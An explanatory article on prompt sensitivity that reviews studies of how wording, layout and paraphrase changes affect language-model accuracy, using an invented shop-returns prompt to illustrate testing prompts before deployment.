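# Prompt sensitivity: whether prompt-engineering advice works, and how to test a prompt before deployment

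## What a prompt is and why its wording can matter

A prompt is all the text that a language model receives before it answers: instructions, examples, reference documents and the user's question. Prompt engineering is the work of writing that text well. OpenAI's developer guide, *Prompt engineering*, defines it as writing instructions such that a model "consistently generates content that meets your requirements". Some advice on how to do this concerns substance, such as supplying the facts a task depends on. Much of it concerns only wording, such as telling the model that it is an expert, putting the important rule in capitals or promising a tip.

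Prompt-engineering advice assumes that wording affects a model's output, and it does. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use "prompt sensitivity" to mean how strongly a model's output depends on the exact wording of its input. This sensitivity is also a risk, because if one rewording can raise a model's accuracy, another can lower it, and someone may make that change by accident while tidying up the prompt.

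### The parts of a deployed prompt

A person who types a question into a company's chatbot sees only a small part of the prompt. The company's software assembles the rest. Here is a short invented prompt for a shop that uses a model to handle returns.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| System prompt | You are the returns assistant for an online kitchenware shop. Decide each request from the returns policy supplied. If the customer gives an order number, look up the order. Reply in two or three sentences, then add a last line with "Decision:" and one of REFUND, DECLINE or HUMAN. Choose HUMAN when the policy does not settle the case. |
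| Example | Request: frying pan, wrong size, still sealed, delivered last week. Decision: REFUND |
| Retrieved document | Returns policy. Unopened items: refund within 30 days of delivery. Faulty items: refund within 60 days of delivery, opened or not. |
| Tool description | look_up_order: takes an order number; returns the item and the number of days since delivery. |
| User input | Hi, I opened my kettle (order 4471) and it leaks from the base. Can I get my money back? |

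If the lookup returns "electric kettle, delivered 40 days ago", the right decision is REFUND, because a leaking kettle is faulty and 40 days is within the 60-day limit for faulty items. This case is easy to get wrong because the request fails both conditions of the rule for unopened items. The customer opened the box, and the 30 days have passed.

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. OpenAI's guide calls much the same thing a "developer message", which its models prioritize over the user's message. The guide compares the developer message to a function in a programming language and the user's message to the function's arguments, because the rules stay fixed while the inputs vary. It suggests putting the assistant's identity first, followed by instructions, examples and background material, but adds that the best order may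 depend on the model.

Examples show the model the pattern to follow, which is called few-shot learning. The policy document is added through retrieval, in which the shop's software searches its own files and pastes what looks relevant into the prompt, because the model's training did not include this shop's rules. A tool description describes a program that the shop's software can run at the model's request. In Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for programmers, a tool has a name, a strongly recommended description and a specification of its inputs. The model produces a request to use the tool, the developer's software runs it, and the result, "delivered 40 days ago", is added to the prompt as more text.

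A developer may not have written or even read all of this. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that the GPT-6 Astra model can be more sensitive than its predecessors to instructions in "skills" and similar files, which an AI agent loads as it works, and recommends auditing those files. An old sentence in the shop's policy document can therefore matter as much as a carefully written instruction.

### From text to an answer

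Before a model processes a prompt, a program that comes with it, called a tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which each position takes in information from the positions before it. It then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one as the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the following token. Tokenizers differ between models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 has a tokenizer that produces more tokens for the same text, so an unedited prompt can still reach a new model as a different sequence of tokens.

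The software often picks each token by sampling, which means drawing it at random according to the probabilities. A setting called "temperature" controls how random the draw is. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, and higher values give less probable tokens a better chance.

Suppose that in the kettle case the model has just written "Decision:" and the probabilities for its next token are 0.55 for REFUND, 0.40 for DECLINE and 0.05 for HUMAN. (The numbers are invented, and each decision is treated as a single token.) Sampling from these probabilities gives a wrong answer in 45 runs out of 100, and two runs of the identical prompt disagree slightly more than half the time. The developer then rewords a sentence in the system prompt, and the probabilities move to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. At temperature 0, the answer changes from REFUND to DECLINE. With sampling, wrong answers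 rise from 45 in 100 to 55 in 100, which a handful of runs would not reveal. Had REFUND started at 0.98, a shift of the same size would have left it by far the most likely answer.

Why should a rewording move the probabilities in the first place? Different words are different tokens, and different tokens give different vectors. Liu and Chu put an approximate ceiling on the consequences. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors that a model computes from two prompts with the same meaning, and let π(y) be the probability of some next token y. For small differences:

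|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

The first factor on the right is how steeply the token's log probability changes as the vector moves, and the second is how far apart the two vectors are. If a model mapped prompts with the same meaning to nearly the same vector, the second factor would be close to zero and the wording would hardly matter. But Liu and Chu found that in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the distance grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones on a set of multiple-choice questions. When they forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the inequality is, because the inequality only sets an upper limit on the difference in log probability. Their largest model had four billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have, so the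 work explains how sensitivity can arise but gives little idea of how sensitive current models are.

OpenAI's help page *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* lists a single extra space, line break or hidden character among the things that can change a model's output. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) reviews studies in which predictions shifted with the prompt's format, the choice and order of its examples, and the presence of irrelevant text. It concludes that a prompt also influences which task the model infers. The one example in the shop's prompt ends in REFUND. A model could learn the layout of a decision from that example, as the developer intended, or it could learn to favour refunds.

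Reruns differ for a second reason besides sampling. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the remaining variation to this rounding combined with server load. A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the software splits up its sums. The same prompt can therefore give different text at different times, even at temperature 0. The differences in probability are tiny and matter mainly when the leading tokens are about equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the effect negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant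 between about 0.2 and 0.8.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured both sources of change. With the older and small gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0, about 24% of outputs were distinct when the prompt stayed the same and 57% when the input was altered. Distinct outputs can still give the same answer. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, two identical requests to DeepSeek's R1 produced the same correct value through derivations that differed token by token. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. *M-GATE* (2026), a grammar and translation benchmark, notes from earlier work that an early difference can grow over the long text such models produce.

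Setting the temperature to 0, as older advice recommended, never quite eliminated chance variation, and it is no longer possible on many current models. Developers using GPT-6 must remove the setting unless they turn reasoning off, which OpenAI does not allow on Astra. Claude models released after Opus 4.6 reject any value except 1.0, according to Anthropic's reference page, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values, according to Google Cloud's documentation. Testers of these models therefore have to run the same prompt repeatedly to measure sampling noise, meaning the differences between those runs.

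### Unwanted change and wanted change

Suppose the shop cuts the limit for faulty items from 60 days to 30. The kettle's owner should now get DECLINE, and a model that kept answering REFUND would be useless however consistent it was. Ma (2026), in *LLMの頑健性と可制御性* ("Robustness and Controllability of LLMs"), distinguishes robustness from controllability. Robustness is the tendency to give equivalent outputs for prompts with equivalent meanings. Controllability is the tendency for outputs to properly reflect differences in meaning between prompts. Prompt sensitivity is the lack of robustness. Minimising it cannot be the only goal, because a model that answered DECLINE to every request would have no sensitivity but also no controllability.

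Ma tested both on a task close to the shop's: sorting travel customers' inquiries into several hundred categories, with a description of each category in the prompt. Accuracy stayed near 90% when the prompt's layout was changed or the prompt was translated into another language, but it fell sharply when even about a tenth of the descriptions were deleted or swapped. Ma concludes that a business gains more from preparing good reference material than from working on phrasing. This conclusion may not apply widely, because it comes from one task with inquiries that a model wrote. Still, the two kinds of edit should be tested separately, since a tester who lumped them together here would have reported that the model was very sensitive to prompt changes.

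It is hard to say when two prompts mean the same thing. Ma counts randomly deleting words as a change that preserves meaning, but observes that deleting many words does not. Ma also classes repeating a category description as a change of meaning, although the repetition gives the model no new information. A more workable test is to count a rewritten prompt as a wording variant if the correct answer stays the same and nothing needed to reach it is lost.

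In the kettle case, "Use the supplied returns policy to decide each request" is a wording variant of the second sentence of the system prompt. Reformatting the policy as a bulleted list, writing its name in capitals or adding a promise of a tip also produces a wording variant, since none of these changes what the shop owes the customer. Deleting the rule on faulty items does not, because the customer is still entitled to a refund but the model no longer has the information to work that out. A wrong answer would then be the developer's fault. Changing 60 days to 30 fails the first condition and is a test of controllability.

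Some edits pass on one case and fail on another. Without the sentence about choosing HUMAN, the kettle's owner should still get a refund. But a customer whose parcel never arrived may be handled wrongly, because the policy does not cover lost parcels and the model no longer has an instruction to pass such cases on. So a developer has to check that the edited prompt gives equivalent results on every test case, including the unusual ones. For tasks with no single correct answer, such as setting the tone of the reply, the quality of the test depends on how well the developer has defined what an acceptable reply must contain.

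### Scoring an answer

Accuracy is the share of test cases that a model answers correctly. A flip is a case that it answers correctly under one wording and wrongly under another. To measure accuracy or count flips, a tester needs answer extraction, a rule or program that finds the final answer in the model's text. For the shop, the rule might look for one of three words after "Decision:" on the last line. When no simple rule works, a tester can use a model judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers.

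Extraction rules can give wrong results. If a reworded prompt leads the model to end with "Decision: full refund", a strict rule may record an error even though the customer gets the right outcome.

### Three views of the same facts

One view is that wording a prompt well is a skill worth learning. OpenAI's guide takes this view, describing prompting as "a mix of art and science" and saying that good technique can bring consistent results. A second view is that wording has real effects, but they are too brittle to rely on, because a phrase that helps one model with one task may do nothing or do harm with another model or task. A third view is that much of this brittleness comes from scoring rules that count a change in the form of an answer as a change in the answer itself.

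The first two views both hold that wording changes answers, but they differ on whether someone who finds a better phrase on one set of cases can expect it to work on new cases or on next year's model. The third view raises a prior question about each flipped answer, which is whether the model decided differently or expressed the same decision in a form that the scoring rule missed. All three views also have to account for the 45 wrong answers in 100 that the invented kettle prompt produced before anyone changed its wording.

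## The case that prompt wording is a skill worth engineering

People who defend prompt engineering as a skill usually describe it as clear communication, and seldom claim to know magic phrases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise*, a guide for office workers, states that prompting "isn't about tricking the model" and comes down to being clear about the job, the context and what success looks like. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) describes it as a form of communication that takes practice. On this view, a prompt is a specification, like a client's brief to an architect. Many answers can satisfy a vague request, but most are of little use to the person asking, and the skill is knowing what to add so that mostly useful ones remain.

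### What the advice recommends

Anthropic illustrates the point with two prompts for a meal plan. The vague one asks for a Mediterranean diet, while the specific one adds that the diet is for someone with pre-diabetes, sets a limit of 1,800 calories a day, and asks for three meals and a snack with full nutritional breakdowns. No model, however capable, could infer the calorie limit from the vague prompt.

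OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* says a prompt should state the goal, relevant context, constraints, required evidence, success criteria and output format. The company's advice to ordinary users is looser. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*, it has four optional building blocks (goal, context, output format and boundaries), and a short prompt often works.

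Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's current reference for developers, compares the model to a brilliant new employee who does not know the firm's norms. It suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, because instructions that would confuse the colleague will also confuse the model. A colleague who read the kitchenware shop's prompt would probably ask about a customer who opened a working kettle and didn't like it. The policy covers unopened items and faulty items, but does not cover this case. The right decision could be DECLINE or HUMAN, and rewording the existing sentences would not settle which.

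Anthropic also recommends giving reasons for instructions, so that the model can generalise to cases the instructions do not mention. Its example replaces a bare ban on ellipses with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and cannot pronounce them. The shop could explain that a program reads the last line of each reply, which would give the model a reason to write "REFUND" and not "full refund".

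According to the same guide, examples are among the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. They should resemble real cases and vary enough that the model does not pick up an unintended pattern. The shop's prompt lacks this variety because its only example ends in REFUND. Adding one that ends in DECLINE and one that ends in HUMAN would be an obvious fix.

Anthropic warns that longer prompts are not always better and advises users to test each addition. OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests, while cutting the number of tokens by 41–66%. It recommends removing one group of instructions, examples or tools at a time and rerunning the same tests. It also recommends keeping the examples and style rules that express a product requirement or correct a measured failure.

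The guides give few other measurements, so a reader mostly has to take the advice on trust or test it. When a technique names a model, Anthropic's guide advises developers to treat it as measured on that model and to test it on their own cases before applying it to another model. For example, the guide says that asking a model to check its answer before finishing catches errors reliably, but that developers should delete this request from prompts for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work and may overdo it.

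### What a prompt loses by leaving things out

The most direct evidence on whether a fuller specification is better comes from *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20. Scripts and model judges then checked the outputs against all 20, so the researchers could compare how often a model met the same requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

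Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy on it by 22.6% on average. But in 41.1% of cases, models still met the unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did this far more often for format requirements (70.7%) than for conditional ones (22.9%), such as warning a traveller about the weather when it matters. The shop's instruction to choose HUMAN when the policy does not settle a case is conditional, so it is probably more worth including than an instruction to write in complete sentences, which models would probably follow unprompted.

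Stating a requirement in the prompt also made it less likely to break when the model was updated. Across updates within the GPT-4o and Llama 3 families, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text, one GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce it. A developer who relies on a model's default behavior may not realize that something is a requirement until an update breaks it.

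The experiment supports the idea that prompt wording is a skill, because stating every requirement can make models less accurate. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, average accuracy fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Developers therefore have to choose which requirements to include. They do not seem to choose well, since models met 65.2% of the requirements that Yang and colleagues took from real developers' prompts even when the prompt left them out. An automatic search over which requirements to include raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The models tested are old, and current ones can very likely follow more instructions at once, but OpenAI's result with leaner prompts for GPT-5.6 suggests that the trade-off remains.

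It is less clear that teaching people to write fuller prompts improves their work. *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026) compared raw prompts with prompts improved using a checklist, across four types of task and three AI systems, and the checklist prompts had the highest average score. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), professional software developers wrote clear prompts but tended to omit constraints, unusual cases and context. An hour with an AI tutor raised the average quality score of their prompts from 63.0 to 71.7. However, the judge was a model with the same set-up as the tutor's own evaluator, and it graded the prompts rather than the resulting code, so the developers may simply have learned what the tutor rated highly. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) did measure task performance, among students programming with a language model, and found no significant difference between groups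 with different prompting habits.

### How people adapted to a better model

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, published in *Information Systems Research*, measured what prompting contributes when a model improves. It analysed nearly 37,000 prompts that 3,750 people wrote for image generators. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompt first. Participants did not know which they had. Each had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic payment.

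In one experiment they tried to reproduce a given picture. In the other they designed a logo from a short brief, such as one for a Vermont brewery that wanted a pine tree, hops and barley. People using DALL-E 3 did better at both. To find out why, the researchers took the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. If Q is the average quality of the images, the gain splits into two parts:

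model effect = Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)

prompting effect = Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| How quality was measured | Software's estimate of similarity to the target | Model judge's choices between pairs of logos |
| Total gain from DALL-E 3, in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share due to the model | 51% | 93% |
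| Share due to changed prompts | 48% | 7% (not statistically significant) |
| Effect of automatic rewriting | Cut the gain from DALL-E 3 by 58% | No significant change |

The 48% is a share of a small gain, 0.19 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely results are spread). The contrast with the logo task is also smaller than it looks in percentages. Multiplying each share by its task's total gain gives a prompting effect of about 0.09 standard deviations for copying and 0.04 for logos. Most of the contrast comes from how much more the new model improved the logos, though the comparison is rough because the two tasks measure quality differently.

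Because the researchers assigned people to models at random, the copying result is good evidence that working with a better model caused people to write prompts that suited it better. The participants were members of the public, and they learned by looking at the images they got back. Those using the better model wrote prompts about 24% longer than those using DALL-E 2, with the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding. The longer prompts had no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2. The experiment does not show which changes to the prompts helped, and it tested two image generators that are now several years old.

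The result on automatic rewriting may be the most useful finding for people who defend prompting as a skill. GPT-4 writes fluent, detailed prompts, yet its rewrites removed more than half the benefit of the new model when participants had a particular picture to copy. GPT-4 had no access to the picture, so any detail it added was a guess, whereas participants could look at the picture and correct their descriptions. In the logo task, which had no single right answer, GPT-4's added details did no measurable harm.

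### The study of 132,000 prompt variants

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tried to identify the words that make a prompt work. They took 12,000 instructions from a public collection covering tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each one ten times, by paraphrasing it, adding irrelevant background, changing its style, making its language vaguer or adding typing errors. With the originals, that made 132,000 prompts. A Qwen model answered each prompt, and a Grok model graded the answers from 1 to 100.

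For each instruction the researchers then calculated the average score of its eleven versions and their standard deviation. Instructions with higher averages had less variation:

average score = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

This line accounts for about 70% of the differences in average score. Xie and colleagues call the relationship a scaling law. They also found that the instructions with high scores and low variation used two kinds of language unusually often, technical vocabulary (such as "algorithm" and "protocol") and phrases that specify an action (such as "compare and contrast"). Their explanation is that such language narrows how a model can interpret the request.

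That may be true, but the line isn't evidence for it. Each point on the graph represents a different task, not a different wording of the same task. An instruction that contains "algorithm" is usually about programming, and programming questions may get more consistent answers however they are worded.

The pattern could also appear simply because bad rewrites do harm and good ones have little room to help. Suppose all eleven versions of a task would score 93, but five of the rewrites damage the request enough to lose 20 points each. The average drops to about 84 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to about 10. The fitted line gives an average of about 83 for that standard deviation.

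Two features of the scoring add to the doubt. The Grok model's instructions required it to use the whole scale and give different scores for even subtle differences, which tends to exaggerate variation. Each prompt also had only one answer, so the standard deviation includes sampling noise as well as the effect of the wording.

Xie and colleagues also ran an experiment, which is better evidence of cause. They used a program to rewrite prompts to include technical terms and explicit directions, then compared the results with those from the original prompts on 2,000 samples for each of six kinds of task. By the model judge's scores, variation fell by 23% to 53% in all six. Average scores rose in four, including coding (from 77.2 to 83.2), but fell in creative writing (from 78.9 to 72.6) and slightly in health questions.

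Something in the rewriting caused these changes, but the rewriting altered many things at once. One original prompt asks for a Python function that sorts a list. The improved version asks for the QuickSort algorithm, correct handling of empty lists, a stated average speed and a new list as the result. This rules out Python's built-in sorting function, which the original prompt allowed and most programmers would use, so the answers naturally vary less. Other improved prompts add a role, such as "As a PHP developer", or an output format that the user never requested. The experiment has no condition that changes only the vocabulary, so it cannot show that technical terms help a request that is already complete.

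The fall in creative writing fits what happened with the image generators. A rewrite helps when the added detail moves the answer towards what the user wants, but a program that has no information about the user's goal will sometimes add detail that moves the answer away from it.

### Missing information and decoration

One objection to the skill view is that evidence for supplying missing information is not evidence for embellishing a request that is already complete. The detailed meal-plan prompt is not a wording variant of the vague one, because it changes what counts as a correct answer. If it works better, we still don't know whether putting MUST in capitals or calling the model a world-class dietitian would improve it further. Even Anthropic's example about ellipses mixes the two kinds of change. The stronger version adds a reason and also drops the capitals from "NEVER", so a better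 result would not show which change mattered.

In Ma's travel-inquiry task, rewording the prompt hardly affected accuracy, but deleting or swapping category descriptions did. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, accuracy was 90.4% for the original prompt, 90.6% when Ma turned it into a bulleted list and 90.0% when it was translated into Chinese. Those differences are smaller than the variation between reruns, which was about one percentage point. Paraphrasing most of the sentences also made almost no difference, and GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern. Ma therefore concludes that controllability matters more than robustness in business use, at least for this task.

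Ma and Anthropic agree that giving the model more information works, but they use the term "prompt engineering" differently. Ma treats preparing reference material as an alternative to prompt engineering, whereas Anthropic says prompt engineering often just means adding information to the request.

An instruction that seems obvious to a person can still give a model useful information. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared minimal prompts with prompts that state the task and the permitted answers, using ten versions of each. On multiple-choice questions, the minimal prompts already showed the options, so a person would have known what to do. Adding the explicit instruction raised average accuracy by only about 3%, but it shrank the spread between the ten versions from 20–30% to 2–3%. The models were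 small, with between 3 and 13 billion parameters, and half of them had no training in following instructions. Even for these models, the fuller prompts did worse on a news-sorting task. Where the fuller prompts helped, the result supports specifying the task over polishing the wording, because the choice of version mattered much less once the prompt was complete.

Wording skill also includes making a request exact, which is different from adding facts or ornament. Anthropic notes that a user who asks "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" may get suggestions, while "Change this function to improve its performance" gets the changes. The user may have wanted the function changed both times, but only the second sentence is a request to change it. Choosing that sentence takes some care, particularly with models that follow instructions literally. Promising a tip does not make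 a request more exact, so if it improves the answers, it must do so in some other way. Only a comparison that changes nothing else can show that it does.

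## The case that wording effects are too brittle to rely on

Sceptics of prompt engineering agree that wording changes a model's answers, but they think the changes are too erratic to exploit. They cite evidence that edits which should make no difference can change a model's accuracy by more than the difference between two models.

### Early evidence from layouts and paraphrases

In 2023, researchers who compared language models usually wrote one prompt for each task and gave it to every model, on the assumption that details such as layout hardly mattered. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested that assumption. They wrote a set of rules for generating equivalent layouts of the same prompt. The rules could change the capitals in a label such as "Passage", the punctuation after it, the spacing between fields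 or the numbering of the options, but they left the wording alone. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the researchers drew ten layouts at random, kept the examples in the prompt fixed, and calculated the spread:

spread = accuracy with the best layout − accuracy with the worst layout

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B, an open model. On a task that involved sorting short passages into four kinds of stereotype, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. An answer counted as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the other permitted answers, so random guessing would have scored roughly 25%. The version with colons must have pushed the model towards particular wrong answers, since confusion alone would not have lowered accuracy so far below chance.

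People often quote the 76 points, but the median describes a typical task better. The spread also depends on how many layouts a tester tries, because only the two extremes count. With 320 layouts per task, the median was 17.1 points for Llama 2 70B and 6.4 points for the commercial model GPT-3.5, and the maximums were 88 and 56. (The two models are not strictly comparable, because the researchers had to score GPT-3.5 from its text.)

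Large effects alone would not refute the skill view, because a skilled person could learn to exploit them. Results that cast doubt on whether anyone could learn the pattern are more damaging. In one task, changing the labels "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. In another, changing "Passage" and "Answer" to capitals raised it from 37.2% to 44.1%. Over all the tasks, capitalization barely predicted accuracy.

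Sclar and colleagues also built chains of three layouts, each made by one small change to the layout before it. If accuracy responded smoothly to layout, it would often rise twice or fall twice along a chain. It did so in 32.4% of chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% for the others. That is about what chance would produce, since three different numbers in random order rise or fall steadily one time in three. The effect of the first change therefore didn't help predict the effect of the second, so a developer who tries to improve a layout step by step is more or less guessing at each step.

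Layouts that worked well for one model did not reliably work well for another either. When Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B beat the other by at least two points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that it lost by at least two points under a different layout.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, asked the same question about the wording of instructions. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the instructions for a range of tasks, and a person removed paraphrases that did not fit the task. This left about 240 instructions per task for a set of simple language exercises and 175 for a set of harder reasoning problems. People wrote the paraphrases for a third set. The study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances.

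Changing one word had large, opposite effects on two versions of the same model. In an exercise that asks for a word that "excludes" a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" cut the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average, but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. In a question about which of two words rhymes with a third, changing a comma to a colon raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 8% to 85%.

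Because models reacted differently, their rankings changed too. On one reasoning task a model called T0pp came first with one paraphrase and ninth with another. To measure how far the paraphrases agreed about the ranking, Mizrahi and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's W. For m instructions that each rank n models, let Rᵢ be the sum of the ranks that model i receives and R̄ the average of those sums:

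W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every instruction, and it approaches 0 as the rankings stop agreeing. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the simple exercises and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the reasoning problems. So the choice of instruction changed the ranking a great deal on the exercises and less on the harder problems, where the prompt also contained an example of the answer format.

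Some of the most striking examples are extremes picked from hundreds of paraphrases, each tested on only 100 cases. With so few cases, chance alone can easily move a score by five points. But chance cannot produce a 77-point jump, and the differences between instructions were statistically significant in 21 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases.

A more serious doubt is whether the models' decisions changed as much as their scores did. On two of the three sets of tasks, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines whether such sensitivity is a flaw in the models or an artifact of evaluation, and the third view of prompt sensitivity rests on that question. The models were also weak by present standards. The largest open model that Mizrahi and colleagues tested had 15 billion parameters.

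### A broader test on newer models

In *Brittlebench*, a Meta-led study, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) extended the evidence to better models and more kinds of change. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each kind.

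| Kind of change | What it does | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word manipulation | Adds typing errors or spaces, deletes minor words, splits or joins words | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.49 | 9.42 |
| Padding | Adds five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end | 1.87 | 0.77 | 6.65 | 21.61 |
| Augmentation | Adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase | 1.56 | 4.75 | 1.88 | 14.78 |
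| Paraphrase | Swaps words, restructures sentences or rewords freely | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Average of the four | | 2.58 | 5.13 | 4.23 | 11.45 |

The averages at the bottom are averages of worst cases. A typical change did less harm, and some changes helped. For example, padding the prompt with spaces raised Claude's accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The researchers' criterion for preserving meaning was essentially the same as the test for a wording variant. To check that their changes met it, they had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest changes: typing errors, deleted minor words, joined words and split words. All but five questions (99.8%) passed. The failures involved words essential to a question's logic, such as a broken-up "greater than". Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's judgements matched theirs 94% of the time.

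This check establishes that a careful reader could still answer the question, but not that anyone would write the prompt that way. The default setting for typing errors gives every word a 50% chance of being selected for one, which is far worse than most customers' typing, and people editing a system prompt don't add five quotation marks to each end. These rows show how models handle damaged input. The paraphrase row is the most relevant to advice about wording, and the two commercial models differ sharply on it. Claude lost less than half a point. GPT-5 lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points under all three kinds of paraphrase, although the loss varied greatly between benchmarks, and the 95% confidence interval for the largest loss runs from 0.7 to 12.4.

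Even the paraphrase row doesn't directly test rewording instructions, because GPT-4o paraphrased the questions themselves. Romanou and colleagues point out that this may have made some questions easier by putting them in more standard language.

#### The variance formula and the brittleness score

Accuracy can stay the same while the individual answers change, because new errors may cancel new successes. To capture this, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let D stand for the question, and let P stand for the version of the prompt:

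Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

To get the first part, take the share of versions under which the model answers each question correctly, and measure how much that share varies between questions. It is large when some questions are easy for the model and others hard, whatever the version. To get the second, measure how much the result varies between versions of the same question, and average over the questions. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total. For a model tested on several benchmarks, the researchers sum over the benchmarks before dividing:

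brittleness score = Σ(variance between versions) / Σ(total variance)

Suppose a model answers four questions in four versions each and gets 8 of the 16 answers right, an accuracy of 50%. If it gets two questions right in every version and the other two wrong in every version, the total variance is 0.25, all of it between questions, and the brittleness score is 0. If it instead gets each question right in two of its four versions, the total variance is still 0.25, but all of it is between versions, and the score is 1.

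The score was roughly one half for most of the open-weight models and above a quarter for the two commercial ones. Because it measures a share of the variance, it is a poor guide to how often a model goes wrong. A model that answers 99 questions out of 100 correctly under every version, and the last one correctly under half of them, has an accuracy of 99.5% and a brittleness score of about 0.5. As a model gets better, its total variance shrinks, and a few unstable questions can make up a large share of what is left. The score also depends on the set of changes, so a tester who used harsher ones would find every model more brittle.

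A second problem is that the researchers ran each version of each question only once. With a case as uncertain as the leaking kettle, the answers would vary between runs of the same prompt, and the formula would count all of that variation as an effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the second part as an upper limit on the effect of prompt changes. Separating random variation from wording effects requires repeated runs and a third term in the formula. The average drops in accuracy are less affected, because random flips in both directions largely cancel out over thousands of questions.

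#### Rankings, reasoning and other tasks

A single change to the prompts altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That is a reason for caution when picking a model from a leaderboard, but the figure includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B started less than two points apart on average, so a small shift, or sampling noise, could reverse them. The correlation between the old and new rankings is a better measure of how much the order changed. For prompts without examples, it was about 0.9 after adding extra spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 after padding with line breaks.

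The researchers tested whether reasoning before answering makes Claude Opus 4.5 less sensitive to misspellings. They applied three kinds of word manipulation, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to work through the problem step by step. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without chain-of-thought, from 92.00% to 89.21%, and by 2.38 points with it, from 93.02% to 90.64%. Reasoning therefore improved accuracy in general but removed only about a seventh of the loss. A model judge also rated the written reasoning slightly lower when the question contained errors, which may explain why reasoning did not help more.

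In the main results, the same three manipulations lowered Claude's accuracy by about five points on average, from only 78.64% on the unaltered questions. The reasoning analysis left out questions where the software could not extract an answer and pooled the rest, whereas the main results average over benchmarks. Either difference could explain the gap. If leaving out those questions explains it, part of the drop in the main results came from answers the software failed to read.

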